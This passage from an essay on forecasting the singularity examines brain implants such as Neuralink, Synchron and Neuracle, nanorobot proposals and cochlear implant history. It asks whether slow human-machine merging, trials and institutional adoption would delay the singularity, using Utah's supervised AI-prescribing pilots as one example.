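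When researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right at about 31 words a minute. He later stopped making sounds and only moved his face, which he found less tiring. That raised his speed in the tests to about 50 words a minute but lowered the accuracy to 96.5%. At home, he averaged 56 words a minute over nearly two million words. He marked 53% of his sentences as exactly right and corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right. He often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect score less likely. Without the implant, he could communicate at 6.8 words a minute through an expert interpreter or 6.3 with a mouse that he moved with his head. He kept a full-time job while using the implant.

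Other participants have reached higher speeds in the laboratory. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists earlier results of 78 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary and 62 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary. It gives the rate of natural conversation as 160 words a minute. This man's rate of 56 was slower, but he could use the system for up to 19 hours a day without a researcher in the house.

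An implant can also let people with paralysis type by attempting the usual finger movements. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with two participants in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*. One reached 110 characters a minute, or about 22 words, which *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* calls the state of the art for this method. He had started at 30 to 40 characters a minute. The decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy hardly changed, so most of the gain seems to have come from practice. The other participant reached 47 characters a minute, and the device worked well after as few as 30 practice sentences (Nature Asia, 2026).

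These results are wonderful for people who cannot speak or move, but they are a long way from a merger. If every word in a 125,000-word vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits of information, so 56 words a minute would be about 16 bits a second. Real sentences are more predictable, so the true rate is lower, and even 16 bits a second is far below the 100 that Vinge had in mind for stroke victims. A perfect speech implant, at 160 words a minute, would only match a healthy speaker.

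For some tasks, the participant's eye tracker, a camera that needs no surgery, works better than his implant. Card and colleagues compared the two for controlling a cursor, which he did with the implant by imagining hand movements. On a grid of small squares, the implant carried 2.9 bits a second and the eye tracker 0.8. On a grid of large squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits a second to the implant's 1.7.

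### The interface problem since 2008

Science journalist John Horgan described the difficulties of brain interfaces in a 2008 IEEE Spectrum special report (Zorpette and Horgan). Electrodes were then the only way to observe and influence neurons precisely, and surgeons had to drill through the skull to implant them, which risked infection and brain damage. Horgan thought most people underestimated how messy and dangerous this was, and reported that even believers in the singularity accepted that no existing interface could do what they needed.

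The brain-computer interfaces that give the best results still require surgeons to open the skull. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews the medical evidence and warns against treating any design as generally safe. The patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and doctors have learned little from devices they have removed. Nobody has enough data to offer an implant to a healthy person in good conscience, though this doesn't mean that the implants are dangerous.

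Scarring looks less serious than it did in 2008. Brain tissue reacts to an electrode as it would to an injury, and the scar tissue that gradually forms around the metal weakens the signal. Horgan described engineers trying softer conducting materials, coatings that help cells attach, and electrodes that adjust their own position. In Card and colleagues' participant, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array could still pick up spikes over 19 months after surgery. The general pattern of activity during speech also stayed fairly stable, and the software retrained itself in the background to follow slow changes. Electrodes can also fail by slipping out of place. Most of the threads in Neuralink's first patient did so within weeks of the operation in 2024, and the company had to change its software to recover the lost performance.

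Bandwidth and power are harder to improve together. An electrode picks up individual spikes only from neurons within about a tenth of a millimetre, so reading more of the brain takes more electrodes. A million of them, sampled as often as the 256 in the Davis trial, would produce 30 billion measurements a second. An implant has to process or transmit its data without heating the surrounding brain by more than a degree or two. A cable through the skin avoids the power problem, but it can let in infection and ties the user to a machine. The Davis system's four computers fill a cart, and carers need about 20 minutes to connect it each day.

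Horgan's most fundamental point was that no one had any idea how the brain encodes memories. His source was Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh, whose monkeys had learned to control robotic arms through chips in the motor cortex. Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California had suggested that chips might one day let people upload expertise instantly. In 2018, Berger and colleagues reported that electrically stimulating the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, improved patients' scores on a memory test by about a third. The stimulation copied patterns from each patient's own brain when it was remembering successfully. This was progress, but it strengthened memories the patients were already forming and did not add knowledge from outside.

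Speech decoding doesn't solve this problem, because engineers train a speech decoder on thousands of examples in which they know what the participant was trying to say. Nobody can supply such labelled examples for someone's understanding of calculus, and the pattern that represents it may well differ between brains.

Writing to the brain is also much less advanced than reading from it, because a pulse of current tends to activate many cells at once. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, stimulated the brain to aid recovery and also let the patient control a computer. CorTec's chief executive believed it was the first implant to do both. The stimulation was a treatment, though, and carried no messages from the computer.

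### Who has an implant in late 2026

Several companies and research groups have moved beyond single demonstrations, though the numbers are still tiny.

| Developer | Where the electrodes go | People with implants | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Into the cortex, on flexible threads | More than 30 | US regulator allows a pivotal trial |
| Synchron | Inside a vein next to the motor cortex | 10 with the first version | Company has paused enrolment for the second version |
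| Paradromics | Into the cortex | First in June 2026 | Early feasibility study |
| Precision Neuroscience | On the surface of the brain | Dozens, temporarily | US clearance for up to 30 days' use |
| Neuracle (China) | Outside the brain's tough outer membrane | Trial patients, and commercial use since July 2026 | Chinese regulator has approved it |
| NeuroXess (China) | Beneath that membrane | Trial patients | Fast-track review |

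Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes a brain implant that lets users control computers and other digital devices by intending to move. On 25 November 2026, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the FDA has not approved the implant and that the company did not give the size or length of the trial.

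Doctors can implant Synchron's device without opening the skull. They thread a metal mesh tube, called a stentrode, through the jugular vein to a large vein beside the motor cortex, where it expands against the vessel wall. According to *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, ten people have received the first version, one has used it for more than five years, and neither of the two small trials found serious harm from the device over twelve months. In one demonstration, a man with ALS used his implant to control the lights, music, fan and robot vacuum cleaner in his home.

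Signals are weaker through the wall of a vein, and their strength depends partly on how much of the motor cortex the mesh covers. Synchron has tried to make up for this with software, including a language model from OpenAI that suggests replies for the user to choose from. The second version has fewer electrodes than the first, because the company puts a comfortable wireless product ahead of bandwidth. In November 2026, Synchron, which had raised $345 million, paused enrolment after finding problems with the lead that connects the mesh to the implanted electronics. The FDA had not ordered the pause, and the company had not identified a safety problem.

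Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, had used its implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Her device sits entirely under the skin and transmits wirelessly, so she doesn't need the sockets and cables of the Davis system. The company also found that attempted and imagined speech produced different patterns of brain activity, which could eventually help people who can't attempt to speak at all. It did not publish a speed or an error rate, and a successful call chosen for a press release is weaker evidence than two years of home use.

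China was the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface for sale. Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, reports that the national regulator registered Neuracle's NEO system on 13 March 2026. Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, also describes it as the first such device to win approval for clinical use anywhere. Liu adds that on 13 July surgeons in Shanghai implanted it in the first commercial patient, a man who had lost much of the use of his hand in a car accident ten years earlier. The system reads signals from outside the brain's outer membrane and uses them to control an assistive device that moves the hand. A competing Shanghai company, NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July with an implant that also aims to restore hand movement, according to Qi (2026), in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI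 gains fast-track approval pathway*.

Neuralink is well behind the schedule Musk gave in 2017. He told the website Wait But Why that the company aimed to bring a product for severe brain injuries to market in about four years (around 2021), and that people without disabilities might be able to use the technology in eight to ten (2025 to 2027). Neuralink did not operate on its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, until January 2024. It still has no product on the market and is recruiting only people with serious medical conditions. Musk did say that the timing would depend heavily on regulators, but most of the delay came before Neuralink had a finished product for them to judge.

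Arbaugh's brain implant lets him move a cursor, play chess and send messages, which most people do with their hands. Software outside his skull interprets his intended movements, and the AI he can reach through a computer is the same one everybody else uses. Arbaugh liked the idea of becoming a cyborg, but *The Merge*, Vance's profile of him for LIFE magazine, goes further and presents him as having AI fused into his brain and as the start of a new era for humanity.

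Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Neuralink hoped to operate on 20,000 people a year by 2031. If it met that target and kept up the same pace, a little over half a million people would have its implants by the end of 2057. That would be a great success for a medical company, but it would reach only about one person in 19,000.

### Counting neurons

It is possible to estimate roughly how long electrodes would take to reach the scale that Kurzweil has in mind. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected published experiments going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at the same time had doubled about every 7.4 years. If the number starts at N0 and doubles every T years, the time it takes to reach N is

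time = T × log2(N / N0)

At one doubling about every 7.4 years, going from 1,000 neurons in 2026 to a million would take about 10 doublings, or 74 years. Reaching the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex would take about 24 doublings, or 177 years.

| Time per doubling | A million neurons | The whole cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 2100 | 2203 |
| 6 years | 2086 | 2170 |
| 3 years | 2056 | 2098 |
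| 2 years | 2046 | 2074 |
| 1.3 years | 2039 | 2057 |

To reach a million neurons by 2057, researchers would have to double the number about every three years, more than twice as fast as in the past. To reach the whole cortex by then, they would have to double it every 15 or 16 months, close to the pace of computer hardware in its best decades.

Implants in people give a slightly faster trend than Stevenson and Kording's. The first participant in the BrainGate trials, in 2004, had 96 electrodes, and Neuralink's first patient, in 2024, had 1,024. That is about 3.4 doublings in twenty years, or one every six years. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and electrode counts don't equal neuron counts, since one electrode can pick up several neurons or none. Neuralink has said it wants more than 25,000 electrodes per implant by 2028, which would be far more than the past trend predicts.

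Recordings in animals have already exceeded the trend. In 2021, a team at Rockefeller University recorded about a million neurons at once in the cortex of a mouse, using a microscope instead of electrodes. The mouse's neurons had to contain a protein that glows when they are active, and part of its skull had to be replaced with glass. The team could check each neuron only about twice a second, which is much too slow to catch individual spikes. Still, a forecaster extending the electrode trend would not have expected a million neurons by any method until about 2100.

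Recording every neuron may also be the wrong target. Card and colleagues decoded speech from a vocabulary of 125,000 words with only 256 electrodes, so a useful link doesn't need every neuron. A few million well-chosen connections might be enough for something that felt like a merger. But the neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that he suspected the brain also computes through genetic and hormonal processes, at scales above and below the single neuron. If he is right, even a record of every spike would miss part of what a person is thinking. Stevenson and Kording counted only neurons that researchers could read, and a merger would also require writing to neurons.

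Neuralink's implant spreads its 1,024 electrodes over 64 threads, so a million electrodes on the same plan would need more than 62,000 threads. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that every thread displaces tissue and describes a possible alternative that would replace these damaging wires with living cells. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where the cells would extend their own connections into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the new cells, and light would send signals to them. The patent, dated 17 November 2026, does not prove that this works in people.

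### Robots in the blood

Nanorobots appeal to Kurzweil because they would avoid both the surgery and the threads. Nearly every neuron in the brain is within about 0.02 millimetres of a capillary, so a robot small enough to travel through capillaries could get close to nearly any neuron. Synchron's mesh is the closest existing device, but it fits only into large veins.

The most detailed designs come from Robert Freitas, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California. His 2008 magazine article *Nanotechnology and Radically Extended Life Span* describes robots two or three thousandths of a millimetre across, less than half the width of a red blood cell, with gears, motors and an onboard computer made from diamond-like material. One design, the microbivore, would catch bacteria on its surface, pull them inside and break them down in 30 seconds. A dose would contain about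 100 billion microbivores. Another design would enter a cell and replace its chromosomes.

Freitas wrote that, "with diligent effort", the first medical nanorobots could reach patients "as early as the 2020s", though he said they were still only theory. To build them, engineers would first need a nanofactory, a machine that uses tiny tips to place atoms one by one to form a gear or a bearing. Freitas and his colleagues had simulated the necessary chemical reactions on computers, and a laboratory in Britain was starting to test some of the tips. Freitas gave the earliest date he thought possible, so he hasn't strictly been wrong, but most of the 2020s have passed and no one has built a working nanofactory, let alone put a nanorobot in a patient.

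Richard Jones, a British physicist, argued in the IEEE Spectrum report that these designs apply the methods of large-scale engineering at a scale where they may not work. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* quotes the main part of his argument. At the scale of a cell's machinery, water behaves like thick molasses. Fast-moving water molecules constantly hit every part, making it bend and shake, an effect known as Brownian motion. Surfaces that come close together tend to stick because of a weak attraction between molecules called the van der Waals force. Proteins are especially sticky, which is one reason bodies reject medical implants, and they could coat a robot and clog its gears.

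Jones thought tiny machines were still possible, because cells are full of them. Proteins make use of conditions that would interfere with a diamond gear. Random bumping brings their parts together, stickiness holds the right parts in place, and many biological motors work by changing shape as molecules attach and detach. He therefore expected advanced nanotechnology to copy biology with soft materials and to take a longer route to the more radical goals. Rigid machines might work only at low temperatures in a vacuum, which would leave them with almost no economic importance and make them useless in a bloodstream.

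The best reply to the point about shaking comes from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he argued that a stiff enough part hardly moves when molecules hit it. For a part that behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the typical size of the shaking is

x = √(kB·T / k)

where T is the temperature and kB is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. A part a hundred times softer shakes by 0.2 nanometres, about one atom's width. Diamond is extremely stiff, so a well-designed diamond gear could keep its teeth aligned. Drexler also planned to put the moving parts in sealed housings, away from water and proteins.

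That reply works fairly well for the inside of the machine but much less well for the outside, which has to touch blood. A nanorobot in the brain would also need sensors on its surface to detect the activity of neurons, and protein could coat them. Freitas published a whole volume on biocompatibility in 2003, but a design study cannot show how real blood would react to a machine that nobody has made.

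The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, replied mainly that Jones had claimed less than IEEE Spectrum's contents page suggested. The page had announced that tiny robots "violate the laws of physics", but Jones never wrote that. In his book *Soft Machines*, he had said that he did not think rigid designs contradicted any physical law, only that their supporters underestimated the difficulties. The Institute agreed that soft machines held great promise for the near future and that work on diamond machines had barely got beyond computer simulation. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about what would be practical.

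So far, events have favoured Jones. Doctors have given billions of doses of vaccines that carry their instructions in tiny balls of fat, which assemble themselves when their ingredients mix. Researchers have also folded DNA into containers that release a drug inside tumours in mice. Both technologies use soft materials and self-assembly, though neither is a robot in Freitas's sense or can exchange data with a neuron. Neuralink's patent on transplanted neurons belongs to the same tradition. Kurzweil's date for nanorobots in the brain is only about eight years away, and new medical devices often spend that long in trials after being built.

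### The cochlear implant

The cochlear implant shows how slowly a device that sends signals into the nervous system can spread. It turns sound into electrical pulses for the auditory nerve, so that deaf people can hear. In February 1957, in Paris, André Djourno and Charles Eyriès placed an electrode on the auditory nerve of a man who had lost his hearing. He could make out the rhythm of speech and recognise a few words, but the device soon failed, and so did its replacement.

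| Year | What happened | Years since 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Djourno and Eyriès stimulate a patient's auditory nerve | 0 |
| 1961 | William House begins implanting patients in Los Angeles | 4 |
| 1978 | Graeme Clark's team in Melbourne implants a device with many channels | 21 |
| 1984 | The FDA approves an implant for adults | 27 |
| 1990 | The FDA approves an implant for young children | 33 |
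| About 2022 | The total reaches one million implants | 65 |

The cochlear implant took 27 years to get from the first experiment to approval in the United States, and about 38 more to reach a million implants. A modern implant with about 22 electrodes lets many users follow ordinary conversation, although many scientists doubted at first that a few electrodes could replace thousands of sensory cells in the ear. The brain learns to interpret the crude signal, much as the participant in the typing study learned to type faster.

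Cochlear implants have given a million people some hearing, but cost, surgery and a lack of referrals have limited their use. By most estimates, fewer than one in ten of the adults in the United States who could benefit have one. Even after nearly seventy years of development, people with normal hearing don't get implants, because the sound is worse than natural hearing and the operation can destroy existing hearing.

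Brain-computer interfaces have developed at a similar pace so far. The first long-term recordings from electrodes in a paralysed person's cortex date from the late 1990s, and China approved NEO in 2026, about 28 years later. If the next stage also took 38 years, the millionth person would receive a brain-computer interface in about 2064.

The cochlear implant alone is a shaky basis for forecasting how brain implants will spread. Brain implants have far more money behind them than cochlear implants had in the 1960s, and AI has already made their decoders much better. But severe paralysis is less common than deafness, and most brain implants go closer to the brain or into it. Neuralink's early growth is also a shaky basis for a forecast, because the number of patients at this stage of a clinical trial depends mostly on how many operations the regulator and surgeons allow. The company went from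 one patient to thirty in 34 months, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a billion people would have its implant by about 2041, much sooner than the history of cochlear implants suggests.

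## Whether slow merging would delay a singularity

The slow progress of implants is the basis for a common-sense objection to early dates for the singularity:

1. A singularity requires people to merge with machines.
2. Biology, clinical trials, surgery and people's consent set the pace of merging.
3. These things do not speed up as computing does.
4. So the singularity will come later than trends in computing suggest.

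Kurzweil already allows for some delay. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the merger in 2045, which leaves 16 years for the slow steps. Those steps would have to take about 28 years to move the date to 2057.

### Whether people have to merge first

The first premise is false as a general claim. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside computers, and a shortage of brain surgeons would not slow that down.

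Some writers have nevertheless argued that the merger will come first. In *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity*, Munkittrick (2011) compared computers to the brain's left half, good at calculation and recall, and people to its right half, good at invention and imagination. His main evidence was Advanced Chess, in which a person plays with a computer's help and the pair beats either one alone. He also thought it pointless to build machines to do what people naturally do well.

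Later events have weakened both arguments. By the late 2010s, a human partner added little or nothing to the best chess programs. Companies have also spent heavily on machines that write, draw and hold conversations, because people are paid to do these things.

In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) made the best-known case that people would merge with machines before robots could take over. He said robots would never take over from us because there would be no purely biological "us" left to take over from. He pointed to the thousands of people with cochlear implants, the first trials of chips in blind people's eyes, and a colleague who was "all human" from the knees up and a prototype robot from the knees down. He suggested that "fairly soon" examiners might have to stop children from switching on their internet implants during the SAT, the US college entrance test. Not long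 after that, he thought, a child might need an implant to have any chance in a new version of the test.

Twenty-six years later, no child has an implant like that. The trends Brooks described were real, but his examples were of people making up for something they had lost or lacked, so they don't show that healthy people will accept brain surgery to do better in an exam.

Brooks made the claim again in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), his contribution to the IEEE Spectrum report. In the version in Zorpette and Horgan, he strongly suspected that truly artificial intelligence would not arrive before 2030. It would need a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. Developing these abilities might take ten years or a hundred. Meanwhile, people would put the machines' technology into their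 own heads and bodies, so they would always be "a step ahead" of the machines.

By late 2026, AI was far ahead of implants. Language models had long since surpassed a four-year-old's language ability, and they don't need a six-year-old's hands to write software or prove theorems. No brain implant let anyone outthink a healthy person. Brooks isn't strictly wrong yet, because his claim was about *superhuman* standalone machines, and the agents that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed at open-ended research. But it looks very unlikely that implants will improve from about one word a second to something like a second mind before AI becomes superhuman, as his claim requires.

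The idea of staying a step ahead is also harder to apply to today's leading AI models, which run on racks of processors in data centres. A person can connect to one but can't have it built into their body, unlike the sensors, limbs and chips Brooks was thinking of. The AI then does most of the thinking, and the pair does better than the AI alone only if the person's contribution outweighs the delay they add.

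A looser definition of "merge" could make the first premise true. Munkittrick counted smartphones as "exobrains" that people carry in their hands, and by that standard much of humanity merged with machines years ago. But installing an app requires no clinical trial or surgery, so the second premise would then be false. The objection works only if merging means putting machines inside people, which only Kurzweil's version of the singularity requires.

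### Whether AI could speed up biology

The third premise matters most for Kurzweil's version. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, disputes a large part of it in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay describes the years after "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought in 2024 could happen as early as 2026. His definition of powerful AI, repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He predicts that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

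He claims that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks enough additional talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many also come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of AI researchers could pursue them in parallel.

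Amodei accepts that intelligence can't speed up everything. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months or more, and studies of people often take years, or decades if the outcome is slow to appear. Some experiments also can't begin until others have finished. He is therefore very sceptical of getting a hundred years of progress in one year, and he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days.

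So he accepts part of the third premise. An experiment on a mouse will not double in speed every year or two, however good the computers are. But he claims that better scientists would need fewer experiments, choose them better and run more of them at once. That seems plausible, though he calls the tenfold figure a guess, and his company sells the technology he is describing.

The table gives rough estimates of when researchers could record a million neurons at once, or the whole cortex, if the trend in recording neurons speeds up in 2030 and stays at the new pace.

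| Speed-up from 2030 | A million neurons | The whole cortex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 2203 |
| 5 times | 2044 | 2065 |
| 10 times | 2037 | 2047 |

If progress were 6.4 times faster, recordings would cover the whole cortex in 2057. If Amodei is roughly right, the slow progress of electrodes since the 1950s is a poor guide to the next thirty years. But recording neurons in a laboratory is a long way from implanting devices in a large part of the population.

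### A perfect implant in 2030

Suppose that at the start of 2030 an AI designs an implant that is safe, lasts a lifetime and lets a healthy person think with a machine as easily as with their own memory. The design work is then finished, so any remaining delay comes from the steps in the objection's second premise.

Even if the implant is perfect, engineers have to build it and test it in animals to show others that it works. By Amodei's account this takes months or more, so a year seems reasonable. Trials in people come next. Neuralink needed 34 months after its first operation to get permission for a pivotal trial, so the early trials might take three years and the pivotal one another two. US rules give the FDA 180 days to review an application to sell a device of this kind, but the review usually takes longer, so it might add another year.

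If surgeons start in 2037 at Neuralink's target rate of 20,000 implant operations a year and double the number every year, they would reach a million people in 5.6 years. The rate in the sixth year would be 640,000 operations a year, or about thirteen for each of the world's roughly 50,000 neurosurgeons. That would be hard to organise but not impossible.

The table compares this ordinary case with two others. In the rushed case, animal tests take six months, and trials and approval together take a year, which is Amodei's figure for getting a very effective drug through the whole process. Surgeons then start at 100,000 operations a year. The last column keeps the ordinary trials but assumes people adopt the implant as slowly as they adopted cochlear implants.

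| Step | Rushed | Ordinary | Slow uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | 6 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| Trials in people | 1 year, with review | 5 years | 5 years |
| Regulator's review | Included above | 1 year | 1 year |
| First million operations | 3.4 years | 5.6 years | 38 years |
| Millionth implant | End of 2034 | 2042 | 2075 |

Rushing the tests and the review saves five and a half years. The difference between fast and slow uptake is more than 32 years, so how many people want the implant and can get it matters far more than how long the regulator takes. The cochlear implant is probably too pessimistic a comparison if the new device is as good as the thought experiment supposes, because healthy people never had a reason to want a cochlear implant.

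Amodei argues that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, and that regulators move much faster when a treatment works very well. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which won approval in nine months. A small trial can show a large benefit quickly, but rare harms take longer to detect however well the treatment works, which is a serious problem for the rushed case.

Statisticians have a simple rule for this. If n people get a treatment and none of them suffers a particular harm, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of that harm is below

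3 / n

A trial of 100 people with no cases of a harm rules out only rates above 3%. To rule out a harm that affects one person in 10,000, a trial would need 30,000 people and no cases. Among a billion users, a harm at that rate, such as a brain haemorrhage, would affect 100,000 people.

The largest COVID vaccine trials enrolled 30,000 people or more, but a nurse can give an injection in a few seconds. At Neuralink's target of 20,000 operations a year, implanting 30,000 volunteers would take eighteen months, and these healthy people would be having brain surgery they did not need. An AI could perhaps predict rare or slow harms by simulating the body, and Amodei hopes better models will reduce the need for repeated trials. Regulators would then have to decide how far to trust the AI's predictions about its own product.

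A million people with implants would also be too few to count as a merger, since they would be roughly one person in nine thousand by the 2040s. If operations kept doubling every year in the ordinary case, a billion people would have the implant by the middle of 2052, but surgeons would then be doing about 650 million implant operations a year, roughly twice the 310 million major operations of all kinds they do now. If they could do no more than 100 million implants a year, the total would reach a billion in 2058. With a limit of 30 million a year, it would reach a billion in about 2080.

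This scenario is the objection's best case for a date near 2057. In it, AI is ready in 2030, trials take their normal time, and surgeons worldwide then spend two decades on a huge implant programme. The match with 2057 is partly luck, since a different surgical limit, or an implant that arrives in 2035, would move the date by years. Robots might also do the operations, which would remove the limit set by the number of surgeons.

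An injectable implant, like Kurzweil's nanorobots, would avoid the problem. Health workers gave about nine billion doses of COVID vaccine in 2021. Trials and consent would still take time, and willingness to consent can vary widely between countries. Brooks noted in 2000 that organ transplants were routine in the United States but unacceptable in Japan.

### When institutions are the slow part

A wider form of the objection drops the first premise. Even if nobody puts a machine in their head, hospitals, courts, schools and companies still have to change how they work before AI can change much else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades.

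They separate four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new AI method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require new laws and different kinds of organisation. Computing trends mostly describe invention, and the later steps have their own speed limits.

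One of their examples is a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It used whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors prescribe them when they already suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting their diagnosis from their own treatment. Mistakes like this are hard to find before a tool is in use, which is a good reason to introduce such tools slowly.

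Learning in the real world can be slow too. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took over two decades because engineers could not put unsafe cars on millions of roads to learn from their crashes. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two resulting delays in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

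Electricity is the historical example of slow merging. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors and lights spread widely without much effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The gains came once they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed working methods and training. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the main effects would arrive in about 2062.

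### Utah's prescribing pilot

A scheme in Utah shows how such a speed limit can work in practice. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to prescribe acne treatments to new patients, and said this was the first time a US state regulator had let AI issue initial prescriptions. A patient aged 18 or over fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), oversight loosens in three stages:

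| Stage | Who checks the prescriptions | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors approve each one before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To move up a stage, the AI must agree with doctors 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from launch. Under the agreement, the state does not endorse the technology, and Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

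Utah had already tried this approach with prescription renewals. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a pilot, begun around the start of the year, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected in Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever anyone makes clinical decisions "without appropriate physician oversight". Utah's medical board also objected. The state answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the AI could not start new prescriptions and had to pass complicated cases to a doctor. By October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) had reported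 three more pilots, including Nolla's.

Both sides can use this evidence. The twelve-week minimum does not get shorter when a better model comes out, because the state wants to see what happens to actual patients. By the rule of three, if none of 500 patients had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, so a riskier treatment would need a much longer trial. Nolla chose acne because it is well understood and low in risk, unlike brain surgery.

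On the other hand, the state went from allowing AI to renew prescriptions to allowing it to write new ones in about nine months. It waived specific rules for individual companies rather than waiting for a general law on AI in medicine. If the stages go well, the share of Nolla's prescriptions that doctors routinely check could fall from 100% to 10% in three months. That is much faster than electrification, although so far it covers only one skin condition in one state.

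### Replies from those who expect rapid change

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "gradual" to "like past technologies" and from there to "normal". This is a fair point about the early years, because a hyperbolic curve is also nearly flat for most of its length. Slow effects in 2026 therefore don't show that the effects will be slow in 2040.

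Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, thinks the real disagreement is over whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that the main limits lie outside the AI system. A better design doesn't give an AI permission to run a hospital or supply the results of a trial that nobody has run. They point out that air traffic controllers still work with mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of delaying its replacement are obvious to everyone.

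They also warn against confusing availability with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. But the same guide reports that use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Users' habits had slowed adoption, and one change to the product overcame much of that obstacle. Amodei expects this to happen more generally. He thinks other factors will limit what intelligence can do at first, but that it will increasingly find ways around them.

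The forty-year lag is most convincing for hospitals and other places where mistakes are serious and someone outside the company has to agree, and least convincing for AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic can give their own agents more work without persuading a hospital, redesigning another company's factory or waiting for a patient to recover. Institutions could therefore delay a singularity in von Neumann's sense, in which ordinary life stops being predictable, until well past 2057. They would do little to delay one in Good's sense. Governments could also slow the laboratories, but that would take a deliberate decision.

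Narayanan and Kapoor do not think the research community is close to AI that improves itself, and they doubt that such AI would lead to superintelligence. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

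## What forecasters have predicted and how well they did

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI is close, while Sam Altman thinks the singularity has already begun. One way to handle such disagreement is to survey many experts and take the median answer, which researchers have done about ten times since 2009. Nearly all of these surveys asked about human-level AI rather than a singularity, so their dates are at best estimates for an earlier step towards one.

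### Surveys of AI researchers

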